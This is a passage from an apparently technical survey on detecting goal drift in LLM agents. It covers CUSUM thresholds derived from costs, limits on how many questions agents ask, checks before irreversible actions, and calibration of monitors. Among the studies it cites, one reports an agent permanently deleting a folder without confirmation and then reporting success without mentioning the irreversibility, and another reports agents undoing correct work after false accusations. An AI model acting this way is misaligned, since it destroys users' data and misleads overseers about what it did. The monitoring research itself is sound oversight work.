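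The researchers tested the formula on pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, two annotators judged the conversation the formula scored higher to be more tiring 75% of the time. The value rating alone matched their judgements almost as often (73.6%), while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance. Needless questions seem to tire people more than long ones do. However, the annotators only read these conversations and did not have to answer the questions during their own work.

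Zhang and colleagues then limited how many questions eight models could ask in simulated customer service. Without a limit, the models averaged 49.4 out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score under the limits, but this makes the limits look better than they are, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score. Questions beyond the third added only 1.8 points per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. A user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit is therefore better off with a limit. On research tasks, where the user had many more clues, limits of one to eight questions saved only 15.6% of the attention on average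 and lost 3.1 points, so no single limit suits every task.

Agents can also choose better questions by checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. When they did this, the demand on the user's attention fell by another 13% with little loss of score. The check removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, checking made the remaining questions slightly worse for the same demand on attention. The record matters in long runs because compaction may remove an answer that the user has already given.

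The formula leaves out waiting time and what the user was doing when the question arrived. It weights every question equally, whether it comes between two tasks or in the middle of one, and whether or not the same person is also answering other agents. For a long unattended run, a designer would have to add these factors.

### Supplying missing information late

The most direct measurements of the effect of delay come from Gulati and colleagues. They used 84 tasks from which Pu and colleagues' method had removed the goal, a constraint, the source of an input or background knowledge. The software supplied the missing information, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format," after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the average number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. For comparison, the agent also attempted each task once with complete instructions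 from the start and once without ever receiving the missing information. The agent could not ask questions, so the results show the value of an answer at each point, separately from the agent's skill at asking.

The experiment consisted of 6,048 runs with four models from 2025. One of the models attempted only the tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that tests how well models use software tools. MCP-Atlas tasks take 6 to 20 actions. Tasks from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, take 6 to 49, and code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro take 1 to 121. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

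| Benchmark and missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
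| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal helps almost as much at 10% of the run as at the start, but it loses most of its value by 30%. In one task, the user asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, meaning CSV, and the agents instead produced JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When the correction came halfway through, two of three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format. Information about missing inputs loses its value more gradually, perhaps because an agent can often find the right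 database by exploring.

Gulati and colleagues explain these differences by the share of an agent's actions that depend on the missing information. If *C*(*t*) is that share of the actions up to time *t*, they propose that

value of the information at *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

Taken literally, this limit is too strict. If every action depends on the goal, *C* is 1 after the first action, and an answer would be worthless from then on. The limit also assumes that agents can't redo their work. It is still plausible that an answer loses value as the agent builds more on a wrong assumption, and that it loses value faster if that work is hard to redo.

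The table does not support the abstract's stronger conclusion that supplying any type of information after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the success rate is 0.71 with goal information at 90%, against 0.46 without it, and late information about inputs and constraints also helps. On MCP-Atlas, late goal information leaves success within 0.01 of the rate without it. For inputs, success falls from 0.33 to 0.25 when the information comes at 90%, but this is a difference of about two cases out of 28. For background knowledge, it falls from 0.60 to 0.40 at 70%, a difference of about one case out of five, and is back at 0.60 at 90%. In the body of the paper, Gulati and colleagues write that clarification has no sharp cutoff after which it becomes useless.

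TheAgentCompany shows no clear timing effect, probably because its tasks are too hard. Even with complete instructions, agents succeeded on only 20% of cases in the goal group and none in the constraint group.

The SWE-Bench Pro results may understate the harm of delay. Some of its tasks take only one action with complete instructions, so for those tasks the message arrives after the first action in all five conditions. The samples are also small, which may be why some success rates are higher than with complete instructions. Another possible reason is that a separate message stands out more than the same words in a long prompt. If so, a reminder during a run could help even an agent that still has its instructions.

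The steep early loss is therefore a result about short tool-use tasks, based on 18 combinations of task and model. In a task of ten actions, 10% is the first action and 30% is the third, so the success rate drops from 0.78 to 0.50 within two actions. It is unclear how this carries over to a 200-step run. The agent might have until step 20 to ask about its goal, or it might already have committed itself by step 3.

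Late information also wastes work. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions before the message that did not appear in a run with complete instructions:

| Information supplied at | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, share wasted | 0% | 9.6% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 21.7% |
| MCP-Atlas, share wasted | 38.4% | 39.7% | 49.2% | 52.6% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, actions wasted | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

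These figures are upper limits, since an agent may learn something useful from actions it would not otherwise have taken. They also show that work done on a wrong assumption is not always wasted. In TheAgentCompany, nearly four fifths of the work before a message at 90% was still useful, because agents have to open the same pages and files either way.

### From missing information to drift

The work lost to drift may follow a different curve from the one in these experiments, where the information was missing from the first step. If the finance agent drifts at step 120, its first 119 steps have served the right goal and remain useful however late the alarm comes. Almost all the work from step 120 until the alarm is lost, because tracing invoices adds nothing to the report. The loss therefore depends mainly on how long ago the drift began, while Gulati and colleagues' curves measure delay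 from the start of the run. A more direct experiment would start drift at a known step and vary when the correction arrives.

Zou and colleagues come somewhat closer, because their simulated users send a message changing their request partway through tasks on websites. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47% of the tasks when the message came after 20% of the original run and 57% when it came after 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate fell slightly with the later message, from 47% to 42%. Without the message, Opus completed 14% of the tasks and Sonnet 13%.

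These results suggest that a capable model can often recover from a late correction. But the researchers created the initial request by altering the final one, so here too the agent started with the wrong version. In one task, the agent compared walking and driving times from the wrong starting point, and could fix this by entering the right one and recalculating the route. Other mistakes can be harder to fix.

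### Actions that cannot be undone

CUSUM keeps the average detection delay short, which minimises the harm only if each step of delay does about the same amount of harm. That may be roughly true while the finance agent is only tracing invoices, but not from step 150, when it starts writing corrections to the ledger. Someone can reverse those corrections, but nobody could take back wrong figures emailed to investors. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action can limit all later corrections, so the harm it does includes everything that follows from it.

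A question about such an action is much less useful once the agent has acted. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents received requests, such as a cancellation, that could apply to more than one record. In one condition, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other matching record in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation went through.

Users also cannot rely on an agent to pause by itself. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task in which the instruction escalated from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything without asking for confirmation, then reported success without mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. In another case, only a lack of funds prevented a transfer of $5 million. The instructions called for both actions, so neither was a case of drift, but a drifted agent could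 be just as careless.

Irreversible actions are rare enough for extra checks to be practical. Anthropic had Claude classify about a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 200-step run would contain fewer than two on average, although some agents send emails all day and others never do.

The agent can therefore require less evidence of drift before an irreversible action than during ordinary work. Suppose the judge from the earlier examples, which flags 5.2% of healthy steps and 54.8% of drifted ones, assesses each action before the agent carries it out. The CUSUM threshold is normally 6.9 but drops to 2.3 for irreversible actions, so a single flag is enough to reach it. If the sum is zero when drift begins and the agent attempts an irreversible action on its third drifted step, the lower threshold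 stops it in at least 68% of cases, compared with 16% for the usual threshold.

Using the lower threshold only before irreversible actions adds few needless questions. In healthy work, the sum is above that threshold, 2.3, at about 7% of steps. With 1.6 irreversible actions per run, this would cause one extra false alarm in about nine runs. If the agent applied the threshold to every step, it would interrupt the user about ten times per run. The actual number of extra false alarms before irreversible actions could be higher than estimated, because a judge may rate a deletion or a payment as more suspicious than an ordinary step.

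*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a similar check on agents that users had falsely accused of mistakes. Many of these agents responded by undoing correct work. In one version, the software blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. This reduced the rate of harmful corrections by 72%, from 41.9 to 11.9, although agents still often admitted to mistakes they had not made. Another version blocked destructive actions only if the recent conversation showed signs of trouble. The rate was slightly lower, at 10.8, so such signs can help determine which destructive actions need a check.

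When the possible harm is very large, a lower threshold may not be enough. In the example above, almost a third of the drifted actions would still go through. An agent should ask before deleting the only copy of a company's accounts, even if no signal suggests it has drifted.

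## Setting the threshold from costs

A detector's threshold trades needless questions against late ones, so the best value depends on how much harm each does. If a designer measures both harms in minutes of the user's time, a short calculation gives the threshold. It approximates the delay to first order as the logarithm of the average run length, divided by the information rate, as in the lower bound. This rough derivation is not a published result about agents, but statisticians have studied closely related problems since the 1950s.

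### A first-order formula

Suppose drift begins with probability *r* at each healthy step, so that about 1/*r* healthy steps pass before each drift. A false alarm costs the user *F* minutes. Each drifted step costs *c* minutes, including the time it takes to undo the work, and the signal has information rate *D*. A detector with an average run length of *A* raises about 1/(*rA*) false alarms for every drift and takes about ln(*A*)/*D* steps to detect the drift. The cost per drift is therefore

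cost = *F*/(*rA*) + *c* ln(*A*)/*D*

A larger *A* reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the lowest cost at

*A* = *FD*/(*rc*)

and the CUSUM threshold is ln *A*. The agent should need more evidence when questions are expensive or drift is rare, and less when drifted steps do more damage. A better signal also raises *A*, because extra caution then adds less delay.

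*Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* (2018) sets a threshold in the same way, by minimising an approximate sum of false-alarm risk and delay cost. It proves that the resulting rule becomes optimal as the delay cost approaches zero. *Multisource Bayesian sequential change detection* (2007) compared an approximation of this kind with exact solutions for eighteen delay costs and found that they agreed well when the cost was small. When the delay cost is large, a designer should check the approximation against exact solutions.

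### The threshold in the finance example

Suppose a needless question takes 5 minutes of the finance manager's time, each drifted step wastes 2 minutes of it, and drift begins on average once in 200 steps. These figures are invented, and the drift rate is deliberately high: about 63% of 200-step runs would drift. With the judge from the earlier examples, whose information rate is 0.96, the best average run length is 5 × 0.96 × 200/2 = 480 steps. The threshold is then ln(480), or 6.2, and the delay is about 6.4 steps.

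She then loses about 13 minutes of work to each drift. False alarms add only 2 minutes, because there are 0.4 of them for each drift. She also spends 5 minutes on the justified question that ends the drift, which brings the total to about 20 minutes.

| Average run length | Threshold | False alarms (minutes per drift) | Delay (minutes per drift) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3.9 | 20.8 | 8.1 | 28.9 |
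| 480 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 12.9 | 14.9 |
| 4,800 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 17.9 |

Setting the average run length ten times too high adds about 20% to the combined loss from false alarms and delay, while setting it ten times too low nearly doubles that loss. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose a higher threshold, unless a single step taken after the agent has drifted could do great harm.

Because the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the formula can be checked by following every value the CUSUM sum can take. At a threshold of 6.2, the true average run length is about 2,200 steps, not 480, because the sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. The delay at that threshold is 6.6 steps. The exact calculation puts the lowest total loss at a threshold of 4.7, which two flags in a row are enough to reach. The loss there is about 17 minutes per drift, compared with 19 at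 6.2, so the formula's error adds only about 2 minutes per drift.

For normally distributed scores, *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) uses a simple correction, Siegmund's 1985 approximation, which adds 1.166 standard deviations to the threshold before calculating the run length. If drift shifts a score by one standard deviation, the information rate is 0.5 and the best average run length in the finance example is 250. For that run length, the threshold is 5.5 without the correction and 3.7 with it.

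### Checking on a fixed timetable

An agent could also ignore the signal and ask at regular intervals. If it asks every *T* steps, drift runs for about *T*/2 steps before the next question, so the cost per drift is about

cost = *F*/(*rT*) + *cT*/2

The best interval is the square root of 2*F*/(*rc*), which is 32 steps in the finance example. The questions take about 31 minutes per drift and the delay adds 32, so the total is 63 minutes, compared with 20 for the CUSUM.

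The gap between the timetable and the CUSUM widens as drift becomes rarer. If drift begins once in 10,000 steps, the best timetable has a question every 224 steps and loses about 450 minutes per drift. The CUSUM threshold rises to 10.1, and the CUSUM loses only about 28 minutes per drift. The time lost grows with the square root of the time between drifts for a timetable, but only with its logarithm for a CUSUM.

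A timetable needs no judge. At one drift in 200 steps, the CUSUM saves 43 minutes per drift, or about 13 seconds per step, so the judge is worthwhile only if a verdict costs less than the value of 13 seconds of the manager's time. At one drift in 10,000 steps, the limit is about 2.5 seconds. The signal must also be strong enough. With the costs in the example, the CUSUM does better than a timetable only if the information rate is above about 0.19. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% has a rate of 0.10, so asking a question every 32 steps would work better.

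*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) develops a more detailed timetable from measurements of how people supervise agents. In a preliminary study, eight people usually checked the agent's result first. If it was wrong, they searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The paper's model estimates how long each of these stages takes and how likely each of the agent's steps is to succeed. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. The checkpoints are closer together where steps are more likely to fail.

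In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, each with an assumed success rate of 87.5% to 93%. The average completion time was 265 seconds with a single check at the end and 229 seconds with scheduled checks, a reduction of 13.5%. Scheduled checks were also preferred by 81% of participants, and each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to review.

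These results come from runs that all contained an error. In a run without errors, the extra checks would only have taken time. The errors were faulty steps, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item, not changes of goal. Still, the study is direct evidence that checking before the end can save a user's time even without a drift signal. The model's success rates can also be updated during a run, so a drift signal could in principle change when the checks happen.

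### False alarms per step and per run

A user is more likely to care about how many runs include a needless question than about the average run length. If the wait for a false alarm is roughly exponential, the chance of at least one in a healthy run of *n* steps is

1 − *e*^(−*n*/*A*)

With an average run length of 480 steps, the chance of a needless question in a 200-step run is 34%. If the manager will accept a needless question in only 5% of such runs, the average run length has to be about 3,900 steps. That increases the detection delay by about two steps and adds a net 2.5 minutes to the time lost per drift, after subtracting the time saved on false alarms.

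The per-run limit therefore has little downside, and a designer might adopt it for reasons the 5-minute figure leaves out, such as keeping the user's trust. But the same threshold would not keep false alarms to 5% in longer runs. In a healthy run of 1,000 steps, its average run length of 3,900 gives a 23% chance of a needless question. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an average run length of about 19,500, which adds another 1.7 steps of delay.

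The cost formula doesn't depend on the length of the run because it compares two rates, false alarms per step and drifts per step. A longer run has more of both. A fixed limit on false alarms per run would make the agent slower to catch drift in long runs, where there is more work to lose.

### A threshold on the probability of drift

Shiryaev's rule needs a threshold on the probability of drift instead. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky give the conversion: if *R* is the running statistic in Shiryaev's rule, the probability of drift is *R*/(*R* + 1/*r*). Using the best average run length as the threshold for *R* gives

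threshold probability = *FD*/(*FD* + *c*)

In the finance example, the threshold is 4.8/6.8, or 71%. After a quiet stretch, one flag from the judge raises the probability of drift to 9%, a second in a row raises it to 53%, and a third raises it to 92%, so the agent would ask after the third flag.

The drift rate cancels out of the threshold, but the agent still needs it to calculate the probability that it has drifted. In the earlier example, with one drift in 10,000 steps, that probability was only 19% after the same three flags, so the agent would keep working. A CUSUM needs the drift rate only once, when the designer sets its threshold, whereas Shiryaev's rule uses it at every step. Shiryaev's rule can therefore more easily handle a drift rate that varies, such as one that rises after each compaction.

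### Questions as paid inspections

Much of the theory assumes that the first alarm ends the problem. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the standard Bayesian version, in which the observer minimises the probability of a false alarm plus a constant times the expected delay. Equivalently, the observer minimises the expected sum of two penalties. The first accumulates until the alarm at a rate proportional to the current probability of drift, and the second is added at the alarm and equals the probability that drift has not begun.

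An agent's question is different because the answer reveals whether the agent has drifted. If it hasn't, the agent resumes work, the detector restarts from zero, and later drift can still do harm. This can greatly change the best time to ask. *Disorder Detection with Costly Observations* (Bayraktar, Ekström and Guo, 2021) gives a formula for an observer who has no data and can raise only one alarm. With the manager's costs, that alarm should come after about 2.5 steps, because a false alarm takes only 5 minutes and ends all further risk. When monitoring continues after each question, an agent without data should instead ask every 32 steps.

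In the paper's main problem, each observation carries a fixed penalty, and the observer chooses both when to observe and when to declare a change. An agent whose questions take up the user's time faces a similar problem, except that the paper's observations are noisy. One truthful answer from a user who understands the question tells the agent whether the goal has changed, so the agent only has to decide when to ask.

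The judge's verdicts are the noisy observations, and they cost money too. *A Quickest Detection Problem with an Observation Cost* (Dalang and Shiryaev, 2015) showed that when the observation cost is moderate, the best strategy has two thresholds. The observer watches only when the probability of a change is above the lower threshold, and raises the alarm when it reaches the upper one. If observing costs too much, the best strategy is never to watch and to rely only on the passage of time. The same reasoning applies when comparing the judge with the timetable.

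Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, studied a two-threshold rule for data that arrive in steps. The probability of a change rises even while the observer skips observations, because each step brings a new chance of drift. Suppose the finance agent calls the judge only after this probability reaches 2%. During quiet work, an unflagged step lowers it to about 1.3%, and two skipped steps bring it back above 2%, so the judge reads one step in three. A flag raises the probability to about 23%, and the judge then reads every step until the probability falls below 2% or the agent asks. When the limits on false alarms and observations are moderate, the designer can set the upper threshold from the false-alarm limit and, separately, the lower threshold from the observation limit.

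A developer may also have both a weak monitor that uses little compute and a strong judge that uses more. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) describes a method that starts with the stronger check and keeps a running sum of evidence. When the sum falls below zero, the method switches to the weaker check until the sum recovers or a set number of steps has passed, then returns to the stronger one. The detection delay stays within a constant of what the stronger check alone would give, however long the average run length is. Because of the forced return, the stronger check is eventually used on some steps even if the weaker one misses the drift. This would partly address the weakness of calling the judge only when the monitor finds something suspicious.

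*Quickest Detection with Discretely Controlled Observations* (Bayraktar and Kravitz, 2012) is the closest match for the case where the user allows only a fixed number of questions per run. The observer in that paper can make a limited number of observations and learns nothing between them, so it can choose the time of the next observation as soon as it sees the last result. An agent with a judge gets information between questions, so it can do better by saving its remaining questions for suspicious moments.

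*Cadence*, a monitor for coding agents, provides some evidence that the timing of inspections should depend on what the last one found. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, first had a second model inspect an agent at fixed intervals on 300 bug-fixing tasks. The researchers separated the tasks by whether the agent had solved them without a monitor:

| | Inspection every 3 steps | Inspection every 15 steps |
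|---|---|---|
| Success on 155 tasks it had failed alone | 23.9% | 14.2% |
| Tokens per task, same group | 0.70 million | 0.49 million |
| Tokens per task on 145 tasks it had solved alone | 0.45 million | 0.30 million |

On the tasks the agent had solved alone, its success rate stayed above 88% at every interval. The agent might have solved some of the failed tasks on a second attempt without a monitor, but that would not explain the difference between the intervals.

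Wang and colleagues' adaptive version lengthens the interval after an inspection that finds at most minor problems, up to a maximum, and returns to the shortest interval after one that finds a severe problem. One agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks with this version than without a monitor. The monitor also gives the agent advice at every inspection and can make it replace a bad step, so the gain does not show the effect of timing alone. The inspections did not involve a user, so the results are more relevant to scheduling a judge than to scheduling questions to the user.

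### Costly steps and the end of the run

The calculation so far uses the same amount of time lost for every drifted step. In the finance example, the time lost per drifted step rises at step 150, when the agent starts writing to the ledger. If it rises from 2 minutes to 10, the best average run length falls from 480 to 96 and the threshold falls from 6.2 to 4.6. The lower threshold should apply a few steps before the agent can write to the ledger, because the detector needs time to respond.

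The comparison is different for a single irreversible action. Suppose the action would do *H* minutes of harm if the agent has drifted, and asking first would waste *F* minutes if it hasn't. Asking has the lower expected loss when the odds of drift exceed *F*/*H*.

With drift once in 200 steps, the odds are about 1 to 217 after a quiet stretch and 1 to 10 after one flag. If a question costs 5 minutes, the agent should behave as follows:

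| Harm from the action if the agent has drifted | When to ask first |
|---|---|
| Less than about 50 minutes | Only after more than one flag |
| 50 minutes to 18 hours | After a single flag |
| More than 18 hours | Always, even if nothing looks wrong |

The earlier rule, to ask after a single flag before an irreversible action, is therefore reasonable for a wide range of harms, but for the largest harms the agent should always ask. Zhou and colleagues also suggest studying compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be. The limits depend strongly on the drift rate. If drift begins once in 10,000 steps, a single flag justifies a question only when the harm exceeds about 41 hours, and the agent should ask every time only when the harm exceeds about 900 hours.

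A question can save less time near the end of a run. With *n* steps remaining, it can prevent at most *cn* minutes of further drift, so it is worth asking only if the probability of drift times *cn* exceeds *F*. Even if the manager's agent has certainly drifted, a question with two steps left takes 5 minutes and saves at most 4. The agent would do better to finish and let her review the result, provided she does review it and the last steps do no special harm. An agent whose last step is to email the report to investors should ask before sending it.

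In the user study of scheduled checks, the checks reduced total time by about 29% when the error came early in the task and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they increased total time by 4.5%, because the check at the end would have caught it soon anyway.

Statisticians have also studied limited runs. Gapeev and Peskir solved a continuous-time version of the detection problem with a fixed end in 2006. In manufacturing, Del Castillo and Montgomery adapted the cost calculation to finite production runs in *A general model for the optimal economic design of X¯ charts* (1996), and Nenes and Tagaras did the same for CUSUM in 2006. But nobody knows exactly when an agent's run will end, so the number of remaining steps has to be estimated.

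### Economic control charts

Factories faced nearly the same decision long before agents did. A machine goes out of adjustment at an unknown time, an inspector measures samples of its output, and an alarm starts a search for the fault. The search either finds the fault or shows that there was none, and monitoring then restarts. Duncan's *The Economic Design of X̄ Charts Used to Maintain Current Control of a Process* (1956) introduced the first cost model for such a chart. Lorenzen and Vance published a widely used general version in 1986. Most of its terms have a counterpart in an agent's run:

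| Factory | Agent |
|---|---|
| Time until the machine goes out of adjustment | Steps until drift |
| Extra cost per hour of faulty production | Cost of each drifted step |
| Search after a false alarm | Needless question |
| Finding and repairing a real fault | Justified question and correction |
| Measuring a sample | Judge's verdict |
| Whether production continues during the search | Whether the agent works while it waits for an answer |

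The last row shows the effect of waiting for an answer, which the simple formula leaves out. If the agent keeps working while its question is unread, drifted steps continue to accumulate. If it stops, every needless question also delays the task. Either way, when a user takes half an hour to answer, the loss from asking is greater than the 5 minutes she spends on the question.

Lorenzen and Vance divide the expected cost of a cycle, from one repair to the next, by its expected length. This gives the cost per hour instead of the cost per fault. When drift is rare, the threshold hardly affects the length of the cycle, so minimizing either cost gives nearly the same threshold.

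Taylor first applied the economic approach to CUSUM in 1968. Goel and Wu's *Economically Optimum Design of Cusum Charts* (1973) shows how to choose the sample size, the time between samples and the threshold to minimise the long-run average cost. Zhu and Park's free software, *edcc*, finds the lowest-cost settings for CUSUM and two other charts. *Markov Chain-based Cost-Optimal Control Charts for Healthcare Data* (2019) extends the approach to monitoring one patient at a time, with separate costs for sampling, false alarms, time in a bad state and treatment. Monitoring one patient is closer to monitoring one agent for one user than monitoring a production line is.

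The standard cost formula is only approximate for charts that accumulate evidence. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi compared it with simulation in 36 cases in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017), using a chart that averages past samples and gives recent ones more weight. The calculated cost differed from the simulated cost by up to 20%, and the error generally grew with the length of the chart's memory. For a chart without memory, the two agreed to within 0.35%. They say a similar analysis applies to CUSUM, but they tested only averaging charts.

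One likely reason is that the formula assumes the chart has just restarted when the fault begins, while a chart in use may already have accumulated some evidence. The first-order calculation for agents makes the same assumption. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi recommend choosing the settings by simulation, and found 10,000 simulated cycles accurate enough. A developer could do this for an agent by replaying recorded verdicts from healthy and drifted steps, as long as the replay preserves the dependence between neighbouring steps.

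Factory designers also combine costs with fixed limits. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay minimise cost and detection delay together, while requiring a minimum average run length and a maximum delay. Their method produces a set of designs in which reducing either cost or delay would increase the other. This suits agents because a user may find it easier to choose between a few such designs than to say how many minutes a late question is worth.

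### Inputs that nobody has measured

The threshold depends on four inputs, none of which has a reliable value for ordinary agent work. The cost of a question is perhaps the least troublesome. For costs between 1 and 15 minutes, the best threshold in the finance example ranges from 4.6 to 7.3, and the delay from about 5 to 8 steps. The cost of a drifted step is harder to estimate, because experiments on late answers measure work lost since the start of a run, not since drift began. It also varies far more between tasks, from a few cents of wasted computing to a corrupted ledger.

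The information rate matters more. The judge's rate of 0.96 comes from failures a researcher introduced deliberately. If its rate for naturally occurring drift is half that, the delay in the finance example grows from 6.4 steps to 11.4, even with the best threshold for the new rate.

The drift rate is the most uncertain input. Lowering it from one drift in 200 steps to one in 10,000 raises the best threshold from 6.2 to 10.1. If the designer kept the threshold at 6.2, the formula predicts about 21 needless questions for each justified one, and a total of about 122 minutes lost per drift instead of 28.

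A developer can partly avoid this problem by recording users' answers. At the best threshold, the number of needless questions per justified one is *c*/(*FD*), which does not depend on the drift rate. In the finance example it is about 0.4, or 0.6 by the exact calculation. If users report that most questions were needless, the threshold is too low, and if almost every question is justified, it is probably too high. This method requires honest answers, enough runs to collect them, and runs long enough for the detector to catch most drift before they end. A user who approves everything without reading would make justified questions look needless, and the developer would raise the threshold when the fault lay in the question.

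## Controlling false alarms when normal behaviour is not known in advance

The thresholds so far depend on knowing how often the judge flags healthy steps. Classical detection theory makes a similar assumption. *Sequential change-point detection*, a tutorial by Wang and Xie (2022), treats the distribution before the change as known, because there are usually plenty of earlier data to estimate it from. Wang and Xie add that uncertainty about this distribution makes false alarms harder to control.

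An agent often has little such data, since each user brings new tasks, tools and instructions, and a wrong estimate of normal behaviour can cause many false alarms. In the finance example, a CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 has an average run length of 4,500 steps if the judge flags 5.2% of healthy steps. If the judge flags 10%, the average run length falls to about 520 steps. At 15% it falls to about 140, and the agent would ask a needless question in three out of four 200-step runs.

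A designer can set the alarm threshold from recorded healthy runs, or use an e-process, a measure of evidence that stays valid under weaker assumptions. E-detectors extend e-processes to drift that begins late in a run.

### Thresholds from healthy runs

The simplest substitute is to calibrate the threshold on recorded runs in which the agent did not drift. The developer computes the detector's score at every step, keeps the highest score from each run, and sets the threshold at a high quantile of these maxima, such as the level that 95% of them stay below. Dubey sets the threshold of the surprise-based monitor this way. Şenol similarly picks the most sensitive threshold that raises alarms in less than a chosen share of conversations in which nothing changes. Neither method needs examples of drift to set the threshold.

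Using the maximum from each run limits false alarms per run, not per step. It also accounts for dependence between steps, because an awkward file that causes several flags in a row raises the recorded maximum.

Suppose the finance team has 99 healthy runs and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest maximum. If the next healthy run takes place under the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This argument requires only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It works for any score, even one with an unknown distribution.

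The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the team might have recorded, and an unlucky set gives a higher rate. Sadhuka and colleagues use a stricter rule that keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen confidence, provided that the runs are independent. For 95% confidence that at most 5% of healthy runs raise an alarm, the team must use the second-highest of its 99 maxima as the threshold. With fewer than 59 runs, no threshold would give that confidence. Dubey requires at least 15 healthy runs, but even if the threshold is the highest of 15 maxima, the next healthy run has a 6% chance of exceeding it.

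The guarantee holds only for runs like the recorded ones. If the recorded runs had 50 steps and the new runs have 200, a false-alarm rate of 5% per run grows to about 19%. Unnoticed drift in the recorded runs raises their maximum scores, so the detector misses similar drift later. Five such runs among the 99 could be enough to set the threshold at their level, so reviewers should check the highest-scoring runs first.

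### When the deployment changes

Dubey calibrated a monitor on the normal behaviour of Qwen2.5 7B, then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with matching tasks, tools and artificial faults. The monitor raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs, and its AUC was 0.527, hardly better than guessing. After Dubey recalibrated it on Llama's own healthy runs, its AUC rose to 0.885, so Llama's failures were not inherently hard to detect.

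The monitor needed a new baseline for normal behaviour, not just a new threshold. The AUC depends only on how the monitor ranks the runs, and at 0.527 that ranking was close to chance, so no threshold could reliably separate healthy runs from failed ones. On another team's runs, the ranking remained useful and only the threshold failed.

Refitting the monitor takes 1.7 seconds, but collecting the healthy runs takes much longer because they must match the deployment in everything that affects the signal, including the tools, the response times and the randomness of the model's output.

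A provider can update a model without any action by the organisation that uses it, as Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance*. They propose suspending the agent after such an update until a new baseline has replaced the old one. They propose the same after a change to the system prompt, which software would detect by comparing the current prompt with the approved version at every run. Suspending a low-risk agent after every update seems excessive. Such an agent could instead ask questions on a fixed timetable, which needs no baseline, until the developer has enough new runs to build one.

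Calibration can also fail when nothing about the agent has changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor compares the average of 100 recent reasoning traces with the average of 500 reference traces. A common shortcut sets the threshold by splitting the 500 reference traces in half and comparing the averages of the halves. But an average of 250 traces is less noisy than an average of 100, so the threshold is too low. On simulated data, this threshold flagged about 90% of the normal agents in the highest-risk group, where the target was 5%. Setting the threshold by resampling groups of 500 and 100 traces, the sizes the monitor compares in use, removed the problem.

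Xie doubts that exchangeability holds for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback and the sources a model consults change. Xie suggests that when a detector signals a lasting change in the system, the developer may have to suspend the calibration and rebuild it.

### Tasks with different phases

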